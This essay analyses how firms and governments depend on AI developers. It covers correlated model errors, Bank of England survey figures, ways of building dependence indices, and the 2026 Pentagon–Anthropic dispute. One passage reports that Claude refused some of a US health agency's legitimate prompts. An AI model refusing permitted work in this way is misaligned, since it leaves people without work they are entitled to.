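Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge whether statements were true. The models' errors on false statements had an average correlation of 0.25, which would raise the rate in the example from 4 to 8 per cent.

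In larger groups of models, shared errors exceed the rate expected by chance by a much wider margin. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. On average, the models were wrong on about 32 per cent of items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong together on fewer than one item in 1,000, but they were all wrong on 51.

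Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2 per cent), so a user could have consulted every model without getting a right answer to them. When Chen put 79 science questions as multiple choice, at least one model got each of them right, but without the options, all the models failed on the same ten. With so many models answering a multiple-choice question, one will often guess correctly.

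Models also tend to give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. Two models from the same company agreed only about two percentage points more often than other pairs. Accuracy mattered more than a shared company, and the most accurate models made the most similar errors.

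Such agreement could greatly affect the people whom models assess. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms hiring for the same kind of job. Each firm chose a model at random to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked people at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 per cent. However, some applicants were probably unsuited to the job, and even perfect judges would have rejected them.

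### Hard questions and shared habits

Models may also fail together simply because some questions are hard. Imagine that half of a test is easy and two models get all of that half right. On the hard half, each is wrong 40 per cent of the time, independently of the other. Each is then wrong on 20 per cent of the whole test, and both are wrong on

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 8 per cent

This rate is as high as the one with a correlation of 0.25, even though the two models' mistakes are independent once we know which questions are hard.

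Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the data that Kim and colleagues had used and allowed for how hard each question was. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some turned slightly negative. But they had to infer which questions were hard from the models' mistakes. If all the models make the same mistake, this method classes the question as hard and attributes the shared error to difficulty. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, they found almost no excess agreement among them. It emerged only as they added other companies' models for comparison.

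Kohli avoided this circularity by measuring difficulty by how much the 100 people disagreed. Difficulty then explained no more than a third of the shortfall in the panel's accuracy in any data set. The models also tended to make the same kind of mistake. When all nine were wrong, about half of their answers were false claims that two sentences contradicted each other. This is good but not conclusive evidence that the models share habits as well as difficulties, because people and models may find different questions hard.

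Models can give similar answers even when there is no right or wrong answer. Kohli cites a 2025 study in which Jiang and colleagues found that models from different developers produced strikingly similar text on open-ended tasks, an effect they call an "artificial hivemind." Kim and colleagues cite another study, by Wenger and Kenett, in which models' answers to creative tasks resembled each other much more than people's answers did.

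Leading models can come to behave alike without their designers intending it or agreeing on anything, because they learn from overlapping parts of the internet. For example, Ball and Hackemann describe how Western models avoid some political topics when people write to them in simplified Chinese, because censorship has shaped the Chinese text available for training. Training methods may also contribute. According to Kim and colleagues, earlier work on computer code found that a model's answers varied less after training on human preferences, a method that most developers use.

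*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) looked for the source of shared errors in forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini estimated the chances of 568 events on the forecasting site Metaculus, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. That figure exaggerates how alike the models are. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so every forecaster's error includes the same outcome. Even people who independently picked numbers near 50 per cent would have highly correlated errors, because their forecasts would all be too low when the event happened and too high when it didn't.

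Before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters on the site were too confident about much the same topics as the models later were, which suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. But the comparison covers only five topics, and the overlap could be due to chance. Spiro checked 179 questions that were open both before and after the release and found no clear sign that the models had shifted people's forecasts towards their own. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect, and these forecasters had little reason to copy the models, which were less accurate than they were.

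### What users can change

OpenAI can fairly reply that its choices are mostly starting points. Users can ask for a blunter tone or a different point of view, save standing instructions, or leave. Software developers can write their own system prompts. Some people do use these freedoms. Most large companies in the survey by Wang and colleagues were testing or using at least three model families, and the programmers Hua studied moved from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 almost at once when they had to.

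Ordinary users seem to change defaults much less often. In August 2025 Altman reported how many people used OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. When users had to select such a model, 7 per cent of Plus subscribers and fewer than 1 per cent of free users did so on a given day. After OpenAI automated the choice with GPT-5, the figures rose to 24 and 7 per cent. OpenAI also changed the model and other things at the same time, but the jump suggests that many people had simply been using the default.

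An experiment would provide better evidence. A developer could randomly assign users different default tones, tell them how to change the setting, and record how many did so over several months. If nearly everyone kept the tone they started with, whichever it was, the designers' choice would matter a great deal. Developers already run such comparisons before launches, but outsiders rarely see the results.

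Instructions also help only with behaviour that users notice and the developer lets them change. A doctor in Groningen, for example, can't edit Epic's prompt. Someone who asks Grok a question on X can't switch off a hidden instruction, though she can ask a different chatbot, which would have been enough in May 2025.

Switching does less to reduce errors that models share. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families, reading each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one method, mixing families cut the correlation between the models' errors from 0.36 to 0.26. Yet the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and with another method that share rose slightly. In Kohli's study, the nine models together were right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best one alone was right 71.8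 per cent of the time. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong on about one item in eleven.

Similar models can still be good substitutes for each other. If two models make the same mistakes in discharge letters, a hospital can replace one with the other and lose very little, so it depends less on either developer. But it gains almost nothing by using the second model to check the first, so it needs a doctor to read the letters.

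## What surveys and indices measure

A hospital can test whether one model could replace another by trying both on its own letters. A regulator that wants to know how a whole industry would cope with such a change has to ask the firms, as Britain's financial regulators have now done four times.

### The British survey of October 2026

On 26 October 2026, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which together regulate Britain's banks, insurers and investment firms, published the latest edition of their survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2026). The survey was open to any firm until 31 July (Berchem, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, 2026). It received responses from 196 firms, 105 of which completed the full version (DIGIT, *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?*, 2026). Of the firms that responded, 86 per cent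 were using AI.

Britain has tens of thousands of regulated financial firms, so the respondents are well under 1 per cent of them. They also volunteered, and a bank with a large AI team may find such a survey easier to answer than a small broker would. Even in a random sample of 105 firms, a result of 24 per cent would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

More firms took part than in 2024, when 118 responded. The regulators warn that changes in the respondents and the survey's scope limit direct comparisons. The questions also changed. The table combines 2026 results from DIGIT and from Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026) with results from the previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Here, "third party" means any outside supplier.

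| What firms reported | 2024 | 2026 | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI from third parties | 33% | 39% | Roughly |
| High-materiality AI from third parties | 35% | 53% | Roughly |
| AI rated high materiality | 16% | 7% | Roughly |
| Share of the three largest cloud suppliers | 73% of cloud providers named | 79% of cloud and computing relationships | No |
| Understanding of AI | 46% of firms had only partial understanding of the AI they used | 24% had deep knowledge of third-party systems, 77% of their own | No |

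The first three rows are only roughly comparable because the 2024 edition counted uses of AI, while the reports of the 2026 results refer to systems, and one system can have several uses.

### More important work for outside suppliers

Materiality is the survey's nearest equivalent to criticality. In 2024 the regulators defined it as the impact of a use of AI, which could include the number of customers affected, the money involved and the possible effect on the firm's solvency. Each firm rates the materiality of its own systems.

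Systems rated high became a much smaller share of the total, although Wraight notes that their number rose. Both can be true only if the total more than doubled. Since about 1.7 times as many firms responded, the typical respondent probably had more systems too.

The figures also make it possible to compare outside suppliers' systems with firms' own. In 2026, the shares rated high were:

Third-party: 7 × 0.53 ÷ 39 = 9.5 per cent

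In-house: 7 × 0.47 ÷ 61 = 5.4 per cent

The same calculation for 2024 gives 17 and 16 per cent, so a bought system was then about as likely to be important as one built in-house. Bought systems are now nearly twice as likely as in-house systems to be important. Firms may have given more of their important work to suppliers. They may also have built many minor tools in-house, which would lower the in-house percentage even if no important system had moved to a supplier.

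Part of the increase in third-party AI comes from a change in what firms use AI for. Operations and IT accounted for 22 per cent of uses in 2024 and 31 per cent of systems in 2026. Outside suppliers already provided 56 per cent of the AI in that area in 2024, compared with about 27 per cent elsewhere. If neither of those percentages had changed, growth in operations and IT would still have raised the overall share:

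0.31 × 56 + 0.69 × 27 = 36 per cent

This accounts for about half of the rise from 33 to 39 per cent. The rest could come from firms buying tools they would once have built, or from differences between the two samples.

A few large firms have a strong influence on these results. According to Wraight, the ten firms with the most systems had 43 per cent of all the systems in the survey. Suppose they also had 43 per cent of the important ones, and bought 70 per cent of those from outside while the other firms bought 40 per cent. The total would be 53 per cent, as reported. It would also be 53 per cent if the ten firms bought 40 per cent and the other firms bought 63 per cent. The other firms depend much more on outside suppliers in the second case, but we cannot tell from the published total which case is nearer the truth.

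Firms also disagree about what counts as third-party AI. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, found in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) that some firms classify outside models they have modified as third-party, while others classify them as internally developed. If ten of every hundred important systems in the British survey were modified outside models that firms had listed as their own, the true third-party share would be 63 per cent.

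### What firms know about the systems they buy

Wraight reports that 24 per cent of respondents had deep knowledge of the third-party systems they used, and that 81 per cent relied instead on vendors' assurances and on contracts. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report on the survey, makes the stronger claim that the 81 per cent relied mainly on vendors' assurances. The two percentages add up to 105, so if they refer to the same group of firms, at least 5 per cent had deep knowledge and also relied on assurances and contracts. For example, a bank may study a system closely and still want a contract that makes the vendor pay when something goes wrong.

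The contrast with the 77 per cent who reported deep knowledge of their own systems may partly reflect a difference in technology. In 2024, the most common type of model in the survey was gradient boosting, which combines many simple decision rules and is much easier to examine than a language model. If firms build the simpler systems and buy the language models, they will know their own systems better whoever the vendor is. The percentages also record only what firms believe they know. Even a frontier model's developers cannot fully explain how it works, so a bank that reports deep knowledge of such a model probably means that it has tested the model well.

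Firms find it hard to check the AI they buy. Wraight reports that 54 per cent of firms had difficulty applying their usual rules for managing model risk to vendors' models, and 34 per cent described limited transparency as a major constraint on using third-party AI.

Respondents also expect to become more exposed. While 40 per cent rate critical third-party dependencies as a high or severe concern now, 63 per cent do so when looking one to three years ahead. In 2024, firms also expected dependence on third parties to be among the risks that would grow most. The managers who made these forecasts may have read the same headlines. Researchers can test the forecasts in the next survey by asking how concerned firms have become.

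### Three clouds and 79 per cent of relationships

The three largest cloud and computing companies accounted for 79 per cent of the relationships that firms reported. Even if the three had equal shares, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would be at least 2,080, so the market is concentrated by the American standard. But each relationship is a link between one firm and one supplier, and the percentage does not show how much work goes through each link.

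Suppose that 100 banks each report one cloud relationship, and 79 of these relationships are with the three largest companies. Then 79 banks each depend on a single large company for all their cloud computing. Now suppose that the same banks report 300 relationships, of which 237 are with the three largest companies. Those companies' share is still 79 per cent, but the average bank has three suppliers and may be able to move work between them.

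Cloud services are also only one part of an AI model's supply chain. In 2024 the regulators asked firms to name their three main suppliers of cloud services, models and data. The three most common model suppliers received 44 per cent of all mentions, up from 18 per cent in 2022. The model figure is better evidence about developers than the cloud figure. However, firms with more than three suppliers had to leave out the smaller ones, so the question tends to make the market look more concentrated than it is.

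British regulators have more authority over cloud providers than over most AI developers. The Treasury has designated four companies, which are parts of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, as critical third parties. This lets regulators oversee the resilience of the services these companies provide to the financial sector. Some belong to groups that build AI models, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list. The Bank of England has told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the AI Consortium, a group of firms and officials, is studying the risks of relying on a few model providers.

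The trade body techUK argues that British finance can be sovereign without owning its technology, provided that it has capability, control and choice. That is reasonable, but the published results don't show how much choice firms have. They show how many important systems come from outside, but not how long a bank would need to replace one.

### The Cambridge survey

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF), at the university's business school, asked financial authorities as well as the industry similar questions in an international survey in 2025 and 2026. CCAF's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) describes AI as rapidly becoming a central part of the financial system. Reportedly, 69 per cent of respondents relied on OpenAI.

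This figure is a percentage of respondents, whereas the British cloud figure is a percentage of relationships. If 100 firms had a total of 200 relationships with AI developers and 69 of the firms used OpenAI, OpenAI would have 69 per cent of the firms but only about 35 per cent of the relationships. Neither figure would give OpenAI's share of the firms' spending or important work.

Some of these firms may use OpenAI for everything, while others may have given a few employees ChatGPT accounts. To measure dependence, researchers would have to ask each firm what it would do if OpenAI's models became unavailable, and check whether the answer was realistic.

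### The Financial Stability Board's indicators

In its 2025 report, the Financial Stability Board sets out what authorities would need to know to judge how much finance depends on outside AI companies. It groups this information under four headings: criticality, concentration, substitutability (how easily firms could replace a supplier) and systemic relevance (whether a failure would damage the financial system as well as the firms that bought the service).

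The Board suggests example indicators that fit these headings:

| Heading | Example indicator | Data needed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticality | A register of critical AI services and who provides them | Each firm's list of AI services and the operations that need them | Somebody has to understand how the AI fits into each firm's work |
| Concentration | Number of critical AI services that rely on one provider or on closely connected ones | The model, cloud and vendor behind each service | Many providers are outside the reach of financial regulators |
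| Substitutability | Cost and performance of widely used AI services compared with each other | Published prices and test scores | General tests may not resemble the firm's tasks |
| Systemic relevance | Number of systemically important institutions whose critical operations use third-party AI | Reports from the largest banks and other institutions | Authorities have to combine information, sometimes across borders |

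It also proposes two more general indicators, the share of AI applications that third parties provide and the number of serious incidents that firms report at AI providers. The British survey measures the first.

The first two headings need different data even when the numbers look similar. A register might show that a bank uses one developer's model in 40 services, of which only two are critical. Counting all 40 would exaggerate the bank's exposure, while counting the bank as one customer would hide the two critical services. To judge systemic relevance, a regulator would also need to know how many large banks have the same two services. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that common technologies and providers are deepening connections across the financial system.

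Connections between providers are easy to miss, since two of a bank's suppliers may run on the same model. The Board also notes that large technology companies increasingly sell both the models and the computing power to run them, so a bank that bought the two from separate divisions of one company would still have a single supplier.

### Why supervisors lack the data

Early in 2025 the Board asked its members how they monitor AI, and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most respondents collected some data on which firms used AI, but only a few asked how important each use was or what difficulties firms had with outside suppliers. Fewer than half collected data every year, and none collected it more often than that.

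Surveys are expensive because firms have to employ people to complete the forms, and supervisors often have to telephone afterwards to find out what the answers mean. Most surveys are voluntary, which leads to selection bias. One authority got a very high response rate to a voluntary survey, which it credited to simple questions that firms with little to report could answer quickly. But it is hard to write a simple question about criticality. A bank's AI manager may know which model reads incoming documents but not that the payments department cannot work unless those documents are read. The Board suspects that surveys alone are not enough to assess criticality.

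Many authorities already require firms to report serious technology failures, but these incident reports do not always show which failures involved AI. They also cover only failures that have happened, so an AI service that has never failed produces no reports, even if a bank would struggle without it.

Supervisors can get some data without asking firms for it themselves. The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they use AI, and the Board has used the answers to follow its spread through American finance. The answers don't measure dependence, and the sample unevenly covers the largest institutions, whose failure could do the most damage. The Board also counts patents, and found that the largest American banks had applied for more than 1,400 AI patents in ten years. This count doesn't measure dependence either, because a bank with many patents may have its own engineers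 and depend less on outsiders, or it may have patented ways of using somebody else's model.

Substitutability is the easiest of the four to get wrong, because anyone can look up a model's price and test scores, which makes it look the easiest to measure from public sources. When the programmers in Hua's study lost access to Fable 5, they moved to a model that scored 11 points lower on a programming test, and their merge rate barely changed. A regulator using only the test scores would have overestimated their loss. The same scores could make changing vendors seem easier than it is for a bank that needs a vendor to sign a contract and accept liability.

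The Board observes that few financial firms could build their own generative AI model, so their choice is often between using an outside model and not using generative AI at all. A good measure of substitutability would therefore compare the model a firm uses now with other developers' models and with staff working without AI.

Regulators have begun to collect some of the missing information for other reasons. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. For services that support important functions, a firm must record how easily it could replace the supplier, whether it has an exit plan and what would happen if the service stopped. Firms make these judgements themselves and have a reason to be optimistic, because describing a supplier as irreplaceable will attract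 the supervisor's attention.

### Scores for whole countries

Maximilian Mayer and Yen-Chi Lu developed the Digital Dependence Index at the University of Bonn. It scores each country by comparing what it gets from abroad with what it provides for itself in digital goods and services, online infrastructure and intellectual property. A score near one means nearly everything comes from abroad. Mayer and Lu found that the United States was much less dependent than other countries, while European countries were highly dependent.

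Mayer and Lu treat a high score as vulnerability, a term they take from Keohane and Nye. But a country that imports all its software from ten interchangeable sellers would score high on the index without being very vulnerable in Keohane and Nye's sense, because it could replace any one seller within weeks. The first edition's data also predate ChatGPT, so readers can learn very little about AI developers from the results.

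Sovereignty indices, such as the Sovereign AI Index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, measure what a country controls for itself. A country can control part of its AI infrastructure and still depend on others for the rest. For example, a government can own a data centre and employ its staff, but fill it with Nvidia chips and use Meta's Llama. Whether an index counts that government as sovereign depends on how much weight it gives to the building, the chips and the model.

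Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool lets users set the weight of each indicator. The 2024 edition combined 42 indicators, including research papers, private investment and new laws, for 36 countries. With the standard weights, the United States came first, China second and the United Kingdom third. The tool measures how much AI activity a country has, but a country with plenty of activity can still depend on foreign models. The United Kingdom's dependence became clear when its AI Security Institute lost early access to American models.

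Many indices also make a country's score depend on other countries. They give the lowest value in the data a score of 0 and the highest a score of 1, and place everyone else in between. Suppose that the countries in an invented index import between 20 and 100 per cent of their AI services, and that one of them imports 60:

(60 − 20) ÷ (100 − 20) = 0.50

The next year, the most dependent country cuts its imports from 100 to 80 per cent, and nothing else changes:

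(60 − 20) ÷ (80 − 20) = 0.67

The first country now appears a third more dependent, although its imports have not changed. An index meant to track dependence over time should have fixed end points or include the original percentages.

### Adding or multiplying

An index that combines several measures also needs a rule for combining them. Suppose an analyst scores three of a bank's tasks from 0 to 1 for criticality, concentration among suppliers and lack of substitutes. Fraud screening is critical and nearly every bank buys it from the same developer, but this bank has a tested standby. Customer support scores in the middle on all three. Pricing unusual insurance risks is critical and the bank's specialised model comes from one of many small developers, but nothing else can do the job.

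| Task | Criticality | Concentration | Lack of substitutes | Average | All three multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud screening | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| Customer support | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Insurance pricing | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.16 |

Averaging the scores makes the bank look slightly more dependent on its supplier for fraud screening than for customer support. Multiplying them reverses the order and makes the bank look almost three times as dependent for customer support as for fraud screening. The methods disagree because two high scores can make up for a low one in an average, but when scores are multiplied, one score near zero pulls down the whole result.

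For fraud screening, multiplying the scores gives a more accurate result. If the bank can switch to its standby and carry on, it loses little, even if the task is important and many other banks use the same developer.

A small change in the weights would also reverse the average. If lack of substitutes counts for a share w of the total, and the other two measures divide the rest equally, fraud screening scores

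0.9 × (1 − w) + 0.1 × w = 0.9 − 0.8w

Customer support scores 0.6 whatever the weights are. Fraud screening scores higher than that when w is the usual one-third, the same when w is 0.375, and only 0.58 when w is 0.4. An analyst who could not say why w should be one-third rather than 0.4 would have no good reason to rank either task above the other.

However, multiplying all three scores ranks insurance pricing too low. The bank would be in serious trouble without its specialised model, but the task comes only second because the market has many developers, who are no help if none of them sells a replacement. A single bank's dependence is a matter of criticality and lack of substitutes, and multiplying just those two scores gives 0.09 for fraud screening, 0.36 for customer support and 0.81 for insurance pricing. Concentration indicates how many banks would be in trouble on the same day, so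 a regulator should report it alongside that result instead of multiplying it in.

Multiplication also magnifies errors in low scores. If the analyst had given fraud screening 0.2 for lack of substitutes instead of 0.1, its average would have risen by about 5 per cent, but its product would have doubled. That difference may reflect only one manager's opinion of the standby. It would be better to measure the loss directly, in money or hours, than to turn opinions into scores and decide how to combine them.

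### The fewest measurements that would track dependence

Four measurements, which firms repeat every year for their most important AI-aided tasks, would be enough to follow the main changes:

| Measurement | How to get it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The value of the task, and how long it can stop before serious harm follows | The firm's records and continuity plans | Criticality |
| The vendor, model developer and cloud behind the task, and behind its standby | Contracts and technical records | Concentration |
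| The time needed to switch to the standby | A drill | The loss during the switch |
| The quality and cost of the work afterwards, with another developer's AI and with none | The same drill, with blind marking where possible | The loss that remains |

British banks and insurers should already have the figures for the first row for many tasks. Since 2022, regulators have required them to identify their important business services and decide how much disruption to each would be tolerable. The second row resembles the European register, with the model developer added. The drills, which are planned versions of the withdrawals described earlier, cost the most. A firm could limit the cost by testing only its five most important tasks and giving the standby a sample of real cases while the usual system keeps running.

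With less than this, important changes would be invisible. Take an invented bank that loses 40 per cent of the value of its AI-aided work while it is switching developers, as the firm in the earlier calculation did. Over three years it uses more and more AI, but it also practises switching and its standby improves:

| | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-aided work | £10m | £15m | £20m |
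| Time to switch | 8 weeks | 4 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Loss of value after switching | 10% | 5% | 3% |
| First year's loss if the developer withdrew | £1.46m | £1.15m | £0.88m |

The bank's reliance on AI doubles while its dependence on the developer falls by about 40 per cent. A survey that measured only how much AI the bank used, or how much of it came from outside, would have wrongly shown growing exposure. It would have shown the same result, correctly, if the bank had neglected its standby.

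The regulator should survey the same firms each time. If 100 banks each needed eight weeks to switch, and 50 new firms that needed two weeks joined the next year's survey, the average would fall to six weeks although no bank had become quicker. The regulator can avoid this by reporting the new firms as a separate group. Two years is also a long time between surveys, since Microsoft normally promises to keep a model available for only 18 months.

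A drill by one bank cannot show what would happen if every bank had to switch at once, so the second row includes the standby. If 40 of 50 banks have named the same developer as their standby, each may pass its own drill in an afternoon, but the regulator would still have to ask that developer how many of the 40 it could serve on the same day.

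## Governments that depend on AI developers

In 2026 the US Department of Defense decided to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop two restrictions on their use. The same year, Britain lost access to Anthropic's newest models because the American government ordered the company to cut off foreigners.

Records of disputes between governments and AI developers are good evidence of what each side could do to the other, especially when both have had to produce documents in court. They are much weaker evidence of what a government loses when it changes supplier, because nobody can observe how the Pentagon would have done if it had kept using Claude, and much military use of AI is secret.

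### What the Pentagon and Anthropic wanted

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a relationship that was good at first. Anthropic received a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon used a version called Claude Gov, which had fewer restrictions than the commercial version. The terms still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets by themselves.

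In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction on its use of Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

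On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, who now uses the title Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and exclude it, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats imply opposite things about the Pentagon's dependence on Claude, because a buyer with a good substitute doesn't need to compel a supplier. At the same meeting Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said he had many other vendors to choose from. People say such things to get a better deal, so what the government did next is better evidence of its dependence.

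### Leaving Claude

Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Most had to stop at once, but the Pentagon and agencies like it had six months. The Pentagon's chief information officer then set a 180-day deadline, which ran out in early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline or how long the replacement took.

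The federal personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury had removed it within a week. Three days after the President's order, the health department told its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests it had no list of either when the ban began. The Pentagon may not have had one either. The appeals court later accepted that the Pentagon excluded Claude completely because examining every contractor's use would have been slow, expensive and uncertain.

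Removing a model from other software is harder than blocking a chatbot. Trade associations told the California court that their members had to re-engineer products they sold to the government. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for its contract with the Food and Drug Administration, but nobody has published how well the substitute performed.

The Pentagon could prepare while Claude kept running, unlike Fable 5 users, whose service stopped suddenly in June. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records Anthropic's complaint that the Pentagon contradicted itself by calling the company a security risk while requiring up to six more months of service. The delay is evidence that switching took time, though any large organisation would want a transition period.

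Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, but it has reason to choose a high figure because it is suing the government. The California court suspended most of the measures within a month. The cost to the government is unknown.

In February the President said the government did not need Anthropic's technology. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model for defending computer systems. News reports cited by the court indicate that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, nevertheless began using it that month. The government apparently had adequate substitutes for much of what Claude did, but still wanted Anthropic's most capable model.

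### A developer's influence as a security risk

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote the four-page memo that justified the designation. He warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government did not answer Anthropic's evidence to the contrary. Once a copy of Claude is on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot see what users type, change the model or shut it down. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new version before approving it. By August the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

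Anthropic influences each new version of Claude through training, and the appeals court majority relied on this. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's observation that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." An old copy of Claude keeps working but falls behind, and its replacement behaves as Anthropic trained it to. The majority considered the company's motives irrelevant because the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

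This describes the dependence accurately. The hospital in Magdeburg is in a similar position with Llama, since it controls the copy it has but not the next model. The California court's order includes a small example of a developer's influence. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which used the commercial version of Claude, found that it refused some of the agency's prompts. Nothing suggests malice, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem, but the agency had needed the company's help to get its questions answered.

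The influence developers have through training is a weak reason for excluding one company, because every developer trains its models. The Pentagon's next supplier will have the same kind of influence, even if it promises to allow all lawful uses, because it could sign the contract and still train its model to refuse some requests. The government told the California court it feared that Claude might be secretly changed regardless of what Anthropic's contract said. Anthropic differed from other developers in that the Pentagon did not trust it.

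The Pentagon had a stronger practical complaint. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either restriction. A commander may not have time for that. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a military cannot plan around a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses of an essential tool. Thayer had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, but the point is fair and a good reason to buy from another vendor. The California court agreed that the Pentagon was free to do so, but objected to the government also punishing Anthropic.

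Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented from the appeals ruling, argued that under the majority's reasoning, the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk becoming a national security threat itself. If she is right, the ruling lets the Pentagon depend less on a developer's consent but doesn't make the developer's model any easier to replace.

### Two courts, two laws

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two separate laws, which is why two courts ruled on what looks like one decision.

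| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 defence procurement law | A 2018 supply-chain security law |
| Source of the risk | An adversary who may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person who may manipulate a product to deny its function |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
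| Lack of a hearing beforehand | Unconstitutional | Justified by the need to act quickly |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Both results can stand, because the 2018 law defines the risk more broadly than the law the California court applied. The appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the narrower definition. But the courts disagree about why the government acted. The California court relied on the timing and on the officials' own words, including Michael's complaint about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The appeals court thought the refusal of the contract term was enough to explain the exclusion.

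The California court also found that the government had acted unlawfully when it banned Claude from other agencies and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. The Pentagon's own exclusion of Claude remains in force. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend it after weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the supply of "vital AI technology" during a war.

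On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November. Morse expects the full court to take it because since 2018 the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026), but three cases are little evidence for a forecast.

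### Britain after June 2026

When the American government cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Britain had no contract to negotiate and asked for an exemption. Koopman (2026), in *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, reported that the prime minister's office had lobbied Washington for days and that a source saw "zero chance" of special treatment. British users got Fable 5 back only when Washington lifted the controls for everybody. They also had to wait twelve days for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, until the US Commerce Department cleared it for public release on 9 July, according to informationmatters (2026), in *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4*.

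In April, the defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that the concentration of AI development in a few foreign countries could endanger Britain's security and freedom of action, the UK Defence Journal reported. But in July the House of Commons science and technology committee found that the government had "no coherent strategic framework" for technological sovereignty, and warned that Britain's access to AI could be "cut off at the whim of its partners".

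In August the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government, asked for an urgent estimate of how much losing frontier models would harm the economy and national security. Lumenova AI's *A Preview of Everyone's Problem* (2026), a vendor's summary of a *Financial Times* report, describes the request. The business department was due to finish the estimate within weeks, but the government does not appear to have published it by early December.

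Any such estimate will depend heavily on what Britain is supposed to have lost. Suppose that British firms do £20bn of work a year with frontier models. If they lose only the newest model for 19 days, and the work they do with it is worth 2 per cent less on an older one, the cost is

£20bn × 19/365 × 0.02 = £21m

If they lose every American model for a year, and the substitutes leave them 30 per cent worse off, it is

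£20bn × 0.30 = £6bn

The second figure is almost 300 times the first, although journalists could report either as the cost of losing frontier AI. The government may also have a reason to keep its figure private. By Emerson's definition, whoever can impose a large loss on Britain has power over it, so publishing the figure would show the US government how much power it has.

### What level of dependence is acceptable

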